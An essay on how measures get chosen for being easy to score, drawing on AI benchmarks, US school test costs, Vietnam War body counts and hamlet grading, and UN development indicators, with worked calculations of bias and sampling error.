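# Choosing benchmarks and metrics by how easily they can be scored

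## What makes a measure easy to score, and why that decides the choice

People who measure the performance of schools, government programmes or artificial intelligence (AI) systems can seldom directly observe what they want to know about, such as whether pupils can write, whether a village is safe, or whether a computer program could do an accountant's work. The thing they want to know about is called a construct. They instead record a proxy, a quantity that is easier to obtain and, they hope, closely related to the construct. There are usually several possible proxies, and people very often choose the one that is easiest to score and least open to dispute. This is sometimes sensible, since a measure that is impractical to apply provides no information. But the result omits whatever was too awkward to score, and readers tend to forget the omission.

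In AI the usual proxy is a score on a benchmark, which researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks and a metric, the rule that turns results into a number. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard reason for using benchmarks: nobody can try a system on every input it might meet, so a sufficiently representative set of examples has to stand in for them all. Much of the trouble with benchmarks is that the examples may not be representative, since there is no particular reason to expect the ones that are easy to score to be a fair sample of the rest.

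### From construct to score

Turning a construct into a number takes three decisions: what the construct means, which tasks call for it, and how to score the answers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a more careful version of this process from the social sciences. It starts with a loose "background concept" and moves to an explicit definition, then to the instruments (annotation guidelines, scoring rules, and procedures for adding up scores), and finally to the measurements.

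Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their running example. A team might define it by certain linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal, and then pay people to count those patterns in a system's output. Crowdworkers are probably the cheapest annotators, though sociolinguists would know more, and Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility will lead a team to revise its definition. This does little harm if the team writes the definition down, because critics can then see what is missing. In their example, a colleague might notice that the patterns do not cover common slurs. They complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the measurement instrument. The scoring rule then becomes the definition by default, and parts of the concept are left out without anyone having decided to exclude them.

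Choosing a measure because it is easy to score can weaken construct validity, the extent to which a score supports conclusions about the construct. This can happen through the choice of tasks or through the scoring rule. Suppose an examination board wants to know how well sixteen-year-olds write English. If it sets multiple-choice grammar questions, which a machine can mark, and no essay, then the essay is a left-out task, one that belongs to the construct but is missing from the measure because it is hard to score. If the board does set an essay but tells markers only to count the spelling mistakes and check the length, whether the argument makes sense has no effect on the mark. Good sense is then a left-out quality, a feature of an included task that matters but that the scoring rule ignores. An outsider can spot the missing essay by reading the question paper, but has to read the candidates'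 essays to spot the missing quality.

AI evaluation has both gaps. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step work) onto all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks centre on programming, while most employment and economic value are in other fields. This could be because designers preferred tasks a program can check, or because the people who build these benchmarks are mostly programmers and may have started with the work they knew.

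The qualities a measure leaves out are harder to find. *GoldiBench* (2026), a study of agents that edit images in professional software, checked PSBench, an older set of Photoshop tasks scored by a model judge, which is a language model that marks another model's output. The judge passed some images that were visibly broken. It also passed 86 to 96 percent of the hard tasks when they were done by an image-editing model that didn't use Photoshop. Skill in using Photoshop therefore made little difference to the score, though measuring it was presumably a good part of the benchmark's purpose.

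### What "easy" consists of

Ease of scoring combines low cost per item, speed, agreement between markers, repeatability, comparability over time and resistance to dispute. A multiple-choice test has all of these properties. Other measures have only some, and institutions differ in which ones they care about.

Cost is the easiest factor to document. After the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils far more often, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, estimated what the tests would cost. GAO's *Title I* (2003) reports that North Carolina, whose tests were all multiple-choice and machine-marked, spent about $0.60 to score each one, while Massachusetts, which used many open-ended questions, spent about $7.00. For the whole country from 2002 to 2008, GAO estimated a cost of $1.9 billion if every state used only multiple-choice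 questions and $5.3 billion if every state added a limited number of open-ended ones. Writing the questions accounts for little of the difference, since it would cost $668 million for the multiple-choice tests and $724 million for the mixed ones. Nearly all of it comes from administration, scoring and reporting, which are annual expenses. Federal funding strengthened the incentive to use multiple-choice tests, as it would cover 151 percent of Alabama's estimated costs for those tests but 62 percent for mixed ones. Even so, 36 states were already using some open-ended questions, in part because officials thought them a better measure of skills such as writing.

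Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks, describes three ways to score AI systems in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first is automatic scoring, in which a program checks the answer by a fixed procedure, such as an answer key or a unit test, which runs the submitted code and compares its output with the expected result. Tasks that can be scored this way are called verifiable tasks. The second is to have a model judge the answer, often by marking it one criterion at a time against a written list called a rubric. The third is human marking, which in its fullest form is holistic judgement, where a qualified person decides whether the whole piece of work is acceptable. Adamczewski thinks human marking would have been "ludicrous" for most of the field's history, because benchmarks had a thousand or so items and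 people's time was far too expensive.

Some evaluations now consist of a single large task that costs too much to repeat hundreds of times. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) spent about $1,000 on having an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They also cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which agents wrote a compiler for about $20,000.

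Speed also matters, because a developer who gets marks back in minutes can test every version of a system, which isn't possible when a panel takes weeks. Slow marking also uses up a fair part of a benchmark's useful life. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks now often saturate within months of release, meaning that scores are so near the ceiling that they no longer separate systems.

Getting human markers to agree costs money. In Massachusetts, where graduation depended partly on the test result, the state required two or three readers for each answer. Answers scored with a key don't require a second reader. But markers can agree without judging an essay well. Two markers who count spelling mistakes will agree almost perfectly about an essay neither has understood.

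Kapoor and colleagues concede that their "open-world evaluations" lose repeatability (the same system gets the same score if someone runs the test again) and comparability over time. Each evaluation gives an agent one long, messy task in a real setting, lets people help it past incidental obstacles, and relies on close reading of the record of what it did. Results can vary more from run to run than between two agents, so the method cannot cleanly rank the agents. The internet also changes, so an agent that takes the same test a year later may find more help online.

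Some benchmark designers accept only tasks that are easy to check. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws lessons from Terminal-Bench, a difficult benchmark for agents that he and many others contributed to, and asks that tasks be "correct, solvable, verifiable, well-specified, and hard for interesting reasons". He also wants problems that an experienced practitioner would recognise as real. Both demands are reasonable, and they are compatible for much of programming, but they conflict in any trade whose practitioners disagree about when a job is properly done.

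### Distrust as a reason to count

Institutions may value resistance to dispute more than any other property of a measure. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argues that public officials took to numbers because of "ineluctable distrust", not admiration for calculation. Officials adopt impersonal rules when other people doubt their judgement and have the power to challenge it. Following a rule protects officials because it makes them much harder to accuse of favouritism.

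Porter's main case in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The engineers had their own ideas about where a dam belonged, and political negotiation settled the rest. A 1936 act then required that the benefits of a flood-control project exceed its costs. As spending grew, so did the opposition. Electricity companies and railways sent people to congressional hearings to ask how the Corps had drawn its samples, predicted freight traffic and picked its interest rates. They stopped few projects, but they made it very difficult to defend a decision by appeal to professional discretion. A worse conflict followed on the Kings River in California, where a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build the same dam. The two agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory results.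 Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. Uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis came from the wish to avoid another such conflict.

In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the American accounting profession made a similar argument, that figures alone mislead and the public should rely on an accountant's interpretation of them. Regulators insisted on standard categories anyway. Porter concludes that strict calculation is often the mark of a weak profession, because an elite is a group that others allow to use its discretion. Economists who do cost-benefit analysis have influence, but it is a power "grounded in a presumption of impotence".

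These cases come from a country where courts, legislators and business rivals could intervene in the details of technical decisions, and Porter does not claim that distrust explains every number. He remarks that where there is money, there are bound to be numbers. Still, he describes quantification as a "technology of distance", a form of knowledge that works among strangers, and that description fits AI research rather well. Competing laboratories have little reason to accept a rival's opinion of its own systems. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho's view that benchmarks were the "secret sauce" of the field's success because they gave everybody a shared target.

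People may keep human judgement out of benchmarks because it is expensive or because nobody accepts a rival's judge. Cheaper marking should bring human judgement back if expense is the reason, but it will change much less if the reason is distrust.

### The streetlight effect, and two laws that differ from it

The streetlight effect is the bias that comes from searching where searching is easiest. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to criticize social scientists in 1964, calling it the drunkard's search. The McNamara fallacy, whose name comes from the Vietnam War, goes further and treats whatever nobody has counted as if it did not matter.

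Noam Chomsky has used the story of the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight as a fair picture of science, which looks where the light is because it has no other choice. Adamczewski makes a similar case for flawed benchmarks by asking people to imagine having none at all. His colleague Greg Burnham adds that a benchmark is a sound guide to tasks much like the ones in it, and that the error lies with readers who take it for a guide to something larger. This defence holds as long as people remember what they wanted to measure, but it also assumes that they can't extend what is practical to measure. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests that they can. It argues that the familiar recipe of short, text-only, easily graded tasks has stopped separating the best systems, and that designers can do better by giving up one ingredient, though this takes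 more time and money. They can still keep grading easy and instead make the tasks longer, add pictures, or set problems that no human has solved.

Writers on measurement often confuse the streetlight effect with two better-known principles. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated at about the same time, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught them the answers to questions on the final test.

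Goodhart's and Campbell's laws both describe what happens after people start to aim at a measure. The streetlight effect can occur without that reaction. Suppose the English examination with no essay is given once, without warning, and no teacher has prepared anybody for it. Neither law would apply, but the results would still be very weak evidence of how well the students write essays. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Fresh, secret questions are a good defence against the Texarkana contractors, but they don't make up for the missing essay.

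The two problems reinforce each other. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough to serve in a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Developers can therefore improve their systems most easily on the tasks that are easy to score, and the performance gap between those tasks and other work may widen after the benchmark appears.

### Two calculations

The following figures are illustrations, with invented numbers. Let a share *s* of the work in some occupation be scorable. A system succeeds at a rate *a* on that share and at a rate *b* on the rest. Its true success rate over the whole occupation is

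*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

A benchmark that contains only the scorable work reports *a*. The overstatement is the difference between the two:

*a* − [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*] = (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*).

With *s* = 0.3, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, the benchmark score is 90 percent. The true figure is 0.27 + 0.35, or 62 percent, so the benchmark overstates it by 28 points.

Leaving out 70 percent of the work distorts the result only if the system performs differently on the tasks left out. If it were equally good at everything, *a* − *b* would be zero and the benchmark would be exactly right; if it were better at the left-out tasks, the benchmark would understate it. The gap is hard to estimate because *b* concerns the tasks that nobody wanted to score. *GoldiBench* gives a rough idea of one such gap. On image-editing tasks from an existing benchmark, across 94 agents, the success rate was 85 percent when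 the task was a plain operation of the interface and 39 percent when the instruction described an edit without naming the tool. The study acknowledges that the two groups of tasks differ in other ways too, so only part of the 46-point difference may come from the vagueness of the instruction.

The second calculation compares bias with noise. A test's root-mean-square error is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and squared sampling error. When the true success rate is near 50 percent, the sampling error of a test with *n* items is about 50/√*n* percentage points, or 1.6 points for 1,000 items. If the 1,000-item test also has a bias of 10 points, its total error is √(10² + 1.6²), or about 10.1 points. An unbiased test of 25 items has a sampling error of 50/√25, or 10 points, so it is about as accurate as the biased test. Adding items to the biased test cannot bring its error below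 10 points.

If each pupil's test is treated as a single item, then at GAO's prices machine-marking 1,000 items costs $600 and hand-marking 25 costs $175. The same $600 would pay for hand-marking 85 items, with an error of about 5.4 points. That error figure favors hand-marking, because it assumes that the human markers have no bias of their own.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey through Facebook with 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high, according to Jesus College, Oxford, where one of the researchers teaches. The large samples had narrowed the error bars without correcting the estimates.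 Statisticians express this loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of the simple random sample that would be just as accurate. By the rule of thumb above, we would expect a 17-point error from a random sample of about nine people.

A large, easily scored benchmark is most defensible when it is used to compare systems. If it overstates two systems by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other removes the bias. Subtraction does not remove noise, but using more items reduces it. With 25 separate items for each system, the error on the difference is about 14 points, and with 1,000 items each it is about 2. Someone who only wants to know which of two similar systems is better should therefore often prefer the large test, even if it is biased. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives some support for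 trusting such rankings. It reports that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem to have little in common. However, it also notes that most benchmarks so far cover narrowly scoped tasks, and it leaves open how far gains from training carry over to work that is harder to verify.

The bias also fails to cancel when the systems do not share it. Suppose the system above, which succeeds on 90 percent of scorable work and 50 percent of the rest, competes with one that succeeds on 80 and 70 percent. The benchmark puts the first ahead by ten points, but over the whole occupation the second succeeds 73 percent of the time and the first only 62 percent. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes a milder form of this problem called the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially reorder the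 methods being compared. A reversal is most likely when one developer has trained hard on scorable tasks and the other has not. A buyer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether that is the case.

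## Counting deaths and grading villages in the Vietnam War

The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against the Viet Cong, who were communist insurgents, and the North Vietnamese army that fought beside them. By 1969 more than half a million Americans were there. Progress was hard to report by naming the towns taken, as an army can in most wars, because there was no front line, many of the Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived near the villages they fought over, and the government might control a village by day and lose it at night.

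The historian Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, thinks the Americans' turn to statistics was perhaps inevitable. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, liked briefings full of figures, but military briefings remained heavily statistical long after he left. The Americans' most accurate figures often described their own efforts, such as how many fortified villages they had built. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols then went where there were the most boats to search, instead of where they were most likely to find the Viet Cong.

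The count of enemy deaths at least measured a result. Washington never permitted a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so the military hoped to win by attrition. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes the goal as the "crossover point", at which Viet Cong deaths and defections exceeded new recruits. On that theory, the military needed a count of the dead to judge its progress. Officials also tracked the ratio of weapons each side captured from the other. This ratio was much more reliable than the death count, but it could not show when the enemy would run out of men.

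### The body count

After a battle, soldiers counted the enemy bodies they could find, and their officers reported the number up the chain of command. The American command in Saigon then added an allowance for men who would later die of their wounds or never fight again. The allowance was at first 28 for every 100 known dead, and 35 by 1967.

Officers who reported low body counts damaged their chances of promotion. According to Moïse, officers commonly included civilians killed in the crossfire or invented a figure. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that when he told callers he had no body count, they told him to make one up, and he would say 250 to get rid of them.

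Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, tried to find out how widespread this was. In 1974 he sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and he published the answers in *The War Managers* in 1977. According to Frank Jones's *Post-War Truth Telling*, 64 percent replied. Of those, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, which compared enemy with American deaths, a "misleading device to estimate progress". One general wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", as quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. These are opinions given after the American withdrawal, and they do not show how large the inflation was. But they are easier to believe because the generals were admitting to something that had happened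 under their own command.

The pressure may also have led to civilian deaths, which would make the body count one of the grimmer examples of Campbell's law. In 1970 the Army's general counsel looked into the accusation that the body count encouraged troops to break the rules protecting civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

The total number of reported deaths may not have been too high, even though some were invented. American artillery and aircraft killed people in places that nobody inspected afterwards, the communist forces often carried off their dead, and disease must have killed many more. Moïse judges that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones, though this can only be an estimate. Errors that cancel in a national total don't cancel for each battalion, so an honest officer whose opponents removed their dead would still have looked less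 successful than one who invented deaths.

The other figure in the calculation, the size of the enemy's forces, was even less reliable. From May 1966 to October 1967 the command kept its count of guerrillas and militia at 112,760, and for even longer it kept its count of political personnel at 39,175. When analysts tried to replace these figures in 1967, their work pointed to a total of well over 400,000, while the press had been told 297,000. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, and his deputy feared the reaction and suggested leaving the militias out. The October report omitted both the militias and the political personnel, and the total fell to 235,852. The enemy's regular forces were growing at the time. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, the command's figure for North Vietnamese troops in the South was 55,744. By July it had conceded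 that the true number was 93,501.

An article in War on the Rocks defends the body count as vital in its proper context, because much of the American effort went into fighting well-equipped, centrally organised units, and it mattered how many of their soldiers died. It argues that Westmoreland went wrong because the Americans vastly underestimated the losses the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could control those losses by choosing when to fight. This correction is fair, but it also weakens the case for the count, because a low count could mean either that the enemy was too damaged to fight or that it was waiting for a better moment. A HistoryNet review of *No Sure Victory*, Gregory Daddis's history of the Army's metrics, questions how anyone could tell the difference.

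### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In January 1967, at McNamara's request, American officials introduced a much broader measure, the Hamlet Evaluation System. Each month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet (a subdivision of a village) using a form that covered thirty-five topics, including Viet Cong attacks, the hamlet's defence plan, schools, medical care, public works and taxation. Staff in Saigon entered the results into a computer. An A meant that the government had essentially eliminated the Viet Cong from the hamlet and provided decent services. Hamlets where the Viet Cong were a significant presence at night got a D. E was worse, and hamlets under open Viet Cong control had a separate category. By Moïse's figures, the share of hamlets graded C or better rose from 40 percent in January 1967 to 81 percent three years later.

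The Army soon hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test the grades. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), teams interviewed the advisers in forty districts, while Vietnamese students separately questioned 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned these interviews into their own grades and correlated them with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

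| Advisers' grades compared with | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | n/a | n/a |

Advisers' and villagers' ratings were within one letter of each other in 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 percent. This was a hard test because the interviews were themselves a rough guide and 82 percent of the hamlets were rated B or C, which left little variation. Pool and colleagues concluded that the rating system was reasonably reliable for security trends and much less so for development, where the advisers were more optimistic than everyone else.

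The advisers' working conditions explain some of this. Twenty-two of the forty spoke no Vietnamese, and three-quarters named the district chief, a South Vietnamese official, as a source. They preferred to see things for themselves, but in seven of the eleven districts that advisers thought least secure, they visited fewer than 60 percent of the hamlets, so they had the least first-hand knowledge where security was most in doubt. The interviewers had the same problem and entered no E or Viet Cong hamlets.

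Sources disagree about whether the advisers cheated. Moïse says that officers often raised the grades because their careers depended on apparent progress. Pool and colleagues looked for grades that crept upward during an adviser's tour and found no sign of it. That test would miss an adviser who was generous from his first month, but his security grades should then have been too high compared with the hamlet chiefs' answers, and on average they were not. The chiefs, however, had their own reasons to report that all was well. Moïse also describes an error that could occur without dishonesty. If the Viet Cong controlled a community completely, the government might not list it as a hamlet, which left it out of the count. Even so, he considers the grades more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength.

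### From 169 answers to one letter

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' impressions did not always match conditions in the villages, so the Americans paid a consulting firm to design an objective version of the grading system. Until July 1969, advisers chose the grades themselves. From then on, they and their subordinates answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer calculated the grades from their answers.

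The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, the computer began by treating the five grades as equally likely and then revised the probabilities after every answer, using Bayes's rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser reports no armed Viet Cong in a hamlet, and that the designers expect this answer from 80 percent of A hamlets, 60 percent of Bs, 30 percent of Cs, 20 percent of Ds and 10 percent of Es. These percentages add up to 200, so dividing each by 200 gives the new probabilities: 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. An A was worth five points and an E one, so the expected score is

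5(0.40) + 4(0.30) + 3(0.15) + 2(0.10) + 1(0.05) = 3.9.

The computer rounded this to 4, a B. It then merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. When it merged two, it took their average and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B.

The grades depended on the percentages, which were guesses. For at least one group of questions, the designers surveyed officers in the field. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. The grades still relied on personal judgement, but it was now built into classified tables that the advisers never saw and could not dispute.

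A single letter grade also hid how weak the government's control was. Moïse describes a policy of "fast-and-thin" pacification, which put superficial control of many hamlets ahead of firmer control of a few. At the start of 1970 fewer than 4 percent of hamlets were graded A, which the share graded C or better would not show on its own.

### Yankelovich's four steps

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich coined the term "McNamara fallacy" in a 1971 speech to marketing executives. He described four steps, each worse than the last. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Next they disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Then they presume it is unimportant, and finally they say it does not exist.

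The Vietnam record supports the first two steps. The boat searches illustrate the first, and the figure of 39,175 political personnel is a clear example of an arbitrary number. The evidence for the third step is mixed. In a well-known story from 1962, the Air Force officer Edward Lansdale told McNamara that his list of metrics lacked the feelings of ordinary Vietnamese people, and McNamara erased the item because nobody could measure it. But the story comes from a memoir, and five years later McNamara asked for a system that covered schools and clinics. From March 1970, Vietnamese interviewers also ran a monthly opinion survey in randomly chosen hamlets, an attempt to measure what Lansdale had wanted on the list. The omission of the militias looks like the third step or even the fourth, but the generals knew the militias existed and left them out because the number was embarrassing. There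 is little other evidence of the fourth step.

Officials did need some measure, and statistics could also show that the war was going badly. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau showed this using the kind of figures McNamara trusted. He was furious and asked the secretary of state to prevent a repetition, but by December he was admitting that the war was going badly. RAND's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), which examines Vietnam and Afghanistan, finds weaknesses in centralised, quantitative assessment and proposes "contextual assessment" instead. This approach might well have preserved more of what advisers knew, but it would not have removed the incentive to please superiors, since the same officers would presumably have written the reports.

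### What the hamlet scores later revealed

The hamlet data were more useful to scholars than to the generals. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, for example, uses them to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled. Dell and Querubin used them to test whether bombing worked, which is difficult because air forces tend to bomb places where the insurgency is already growing. A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed places would therefore make bombing look harmful even if it helped.

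Their solution relies on how the scores were rounded. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, though the two hamlets were nearly identical. Planners saw only a hamlet's final letter grade and used it, along with other information, to allocate air strikes. If hamlets just below a threshold received more bombs and later fared worse than those just above it, bombing is the likely cause. The computer had never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from surviving data tapes and from probability tables found among uncatalogued documents.

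Over the rest of the American war, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The average was 26 percent. The two groups had been similar beforehand. The thresholds made no difference to bombing in 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to the planners. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that the grade affected where ground troops went in the following quarter.

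Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance of an active guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points and the chance of attacks on officials, local forces and civilians by 9 points. It also made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. These estimates are imprecise because the grade thresholds shifted bombing by only 4.4 points, and estimating the effect of the full 26-point increase means scaling up that small difference about sixfold. The standard error for the guerrilla squad estimate implies a range of roughly 5 to 49 points. The result also applies only to strikes that a slightly better grade would have prevented, which excludes targets that planners had good intelligence about and would have bombed anyway.

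Many of the outcomes come from the same advisers' questionnaires, and an adviser might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify a strike. Dell and Querubin therefore checked them against military records and the opinion surveys, which showed a similar pattern. They also found that a strike made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made another strike more likely. Pool and colleagues had thought the overall grades good enough for following progress within a district, a far less demanding use than helping to decide where to bomb.

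## Choosing development indicators when countries lack data

Many poor countries lack basic data about their own people. Some have not held a census for decades, and many do not register most deaths. Anyone who compares development across countries must therefore decide whether to measure only what governments already record or to ask for figures that nobody collects yet, and the United Nations has tried both approaches.

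### Haq's crude index

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and former finance minister, launched the UN's *Human Development Report* in 1990. The usual measure of development was then gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents, which ignores how long people live and whether they can read. Haq had discussed alternatives with the Indian economist Amartya Sen since their student days in Cambridge, according to Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*. Sen opposed reducing something so complicated to one number. Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005) quotes Haq's reply that they needed "a measure of the same level of vulgarity as GNP", though one that took more account of social conditions. He thought a long table of social statistics would never displace GNP but a rival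 ranking might. Sen changed his mind when he saw newspapers around the world covering the report, which was very unusual for a UN publication.

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, education and income. Each is first put on a scale from 0 to 1:

index = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The current Human Development Index (HDI) scores life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years, so a country with a life expectancy of 70 scores 50/65, or 0.77. Suppose its education index is 0.58 and its income index, which uses the logarithm of income per person, is 0.65. Its HDI is the cube root of the product of the three scores, about 0.66. Until 2010, the HDI was their simple average, so a high income could fully offset a low life expectancy. The newer formula makes that harder, but weighting the three equally is still a judgement that no data can confirm.

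Sen himself still called the index "crude" in the 1999 report, as Outlook India's *For Statisticians Only* notes. Sagar and Najam (1998) objected that it ignored the environment, though they agreed that it had broadened the debate about development. The index's great advantage was that most governments could supply a figure, even an old one, for each of its three components. The economist T. N. Srinivasan complained in 1994 that many of the life expectancy and literacy figures for poor countries were outdated or estimated. The index was thus crude partly because of the data, and a more detailed one would have required more guesses. In 2010 the UN added a Multidimensional Poverty Index, which counts each household's deprivations, such as a lack of clean water. By then, enough countries had run the household surveys it requires.

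### The Millennium goals and unrecorded deaths

World leaders signed the Millennium Declaration in 2000, and UN officials turned it into eight Millennium Development Goals for 2015. International agencies led the choice of indicators and drew largely on statistics they already compiled. They tracked universal primary education, for example, by enrolment, completion and literacy, since education ministries keep registers of pupils. Few poor countries tested what pupils learned, so a government could meet the enrolment target with schools that taught very little.

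Maternal mortality was harder to measure. The goal was to cut the number of women who die from pregnancy or childbirth, per 100,000 live births, by three-quarters. To count these deaths, a country must register each woman's death and record whether she was pregnant or had recently given birth. Many countries did neither, including many of those where childbirth was most dangerous.

A country that lacks data on maternal deaths can survey women about whether any of their sisters died in childbirth, but the survey needs to be large because such deaths are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true maternal mortality ratio is 500 deaths per 100,000 births and a survey collects information on 10,000 births. It will find about 50 deaths, with a sampling error of √50, or about 7. The 95 percent range is 36 to 64 deaths, so the estimated ratio could be between 360 and 640. If mortality fell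 by a fifth before the next survey, comparing the two results would probably not reliably show the decline.

The agencies kept maternal mortality on the list and added a proxy that surveys can measure fairly well, the share of births attended by a skilled health worker. Where records were poor, they estimated mortality with a statistical model that used national income, the fertility rate and that same share. If a country with little other data trained more midwives, its estimated mortality would fall whether or not fewer women died. A researcher who used these estimates to test whether midwives save lives would get a result that partly reflected the model's assumption that they do.

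### Indicators before data

All 193 UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in 2015. Diplomats agreed on the 17 goals and 169 targets first, and statisticians then had to find indicators for them, even where no country had ever collected the data. The fullest account is *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), the body of national statisticians that chose the indicators. Statisticians had sent the diplomats 29 technical notes and asked for targets with numbers and dates, but only about 30 percent of the targets set an explicit number to reach.

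The expert group had nine months to produce a list of indicators. It began with 304 proposals, received more than 12,000 comments, and gave up its aim of one indicator per target because many targets covered several things. Governments had instructed some members to oppose politically sensitive indicators.

To keep track of what anyone could actually measure, the group sorted the indicators into three tiers:

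- Tier I indicators have a clear concept and an agreed international method. Countries regularly produce the data, and those that do make up at least half of the countries and half of the population in every region where the indicator is relevant.
- Tier II indicators also have a clear concept and an agreed method, but countries do not regularly produce the data.
- Tier III indicators had no agreed method yet.

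| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

The later two rows come from the United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group* (2025). Mixed indicators have parts that belong to different tiers. The UN had therefore adopted 83 indicators, 36 percent of the list, before anyone had agreed how to measure them. Tier III was empty by March 2020. Most of the work of emptying it was developing and testing methods, but a review that year also deleted six indicators and replaced others, so some that were hard to measure were dropped without ever being measured.

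An indicator can have an agreed method and still lack data. According to IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026), the November 2025 totals were unchanged on 30 March 2026, so 61 indicators and parts of some of the eight mixed ones still lacked regular data from enough countries. Only two indicators had no data at all in October 2025, one of which concerns sexual violence against women by someone other than a partner. The tiers also make data coverage look somewhat better than it is, since a Tier I indicator may lack regular data from almost half the countries in a region. The expert group's review cites a 2023 estimate that only about 55 percent of indicators had sufficient data at country level.

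Progress is even harder to measure, because it takes figures from at least two different years. For the goals on gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice, fewer than a third of the indicators have enough trend data, according to the United Nations' *SDG monitoring in the AI era* (2026). Health, water and energy are among the areas with better records, some of which have enough trend data for more than 80 percent of their indicators.

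### The case for measuring less

The simplest argument for a short list is that nobody can use an indicator that has no data, and the people who would collect the data may have more useful work to do. The economic historian Morten Jerven makes this case most fully in *Poor Numbers* (2013), which describes African statistical offices that struggled to produce even the figures everyone assumed they had. In November 2010, Ghana's statisticians updated the base year of their national accounts, which raised the country's measured gross domestic product by about 60 percent. For years, economists had compared Ghana's income with that of other countries without knowing that the figures left so much out.

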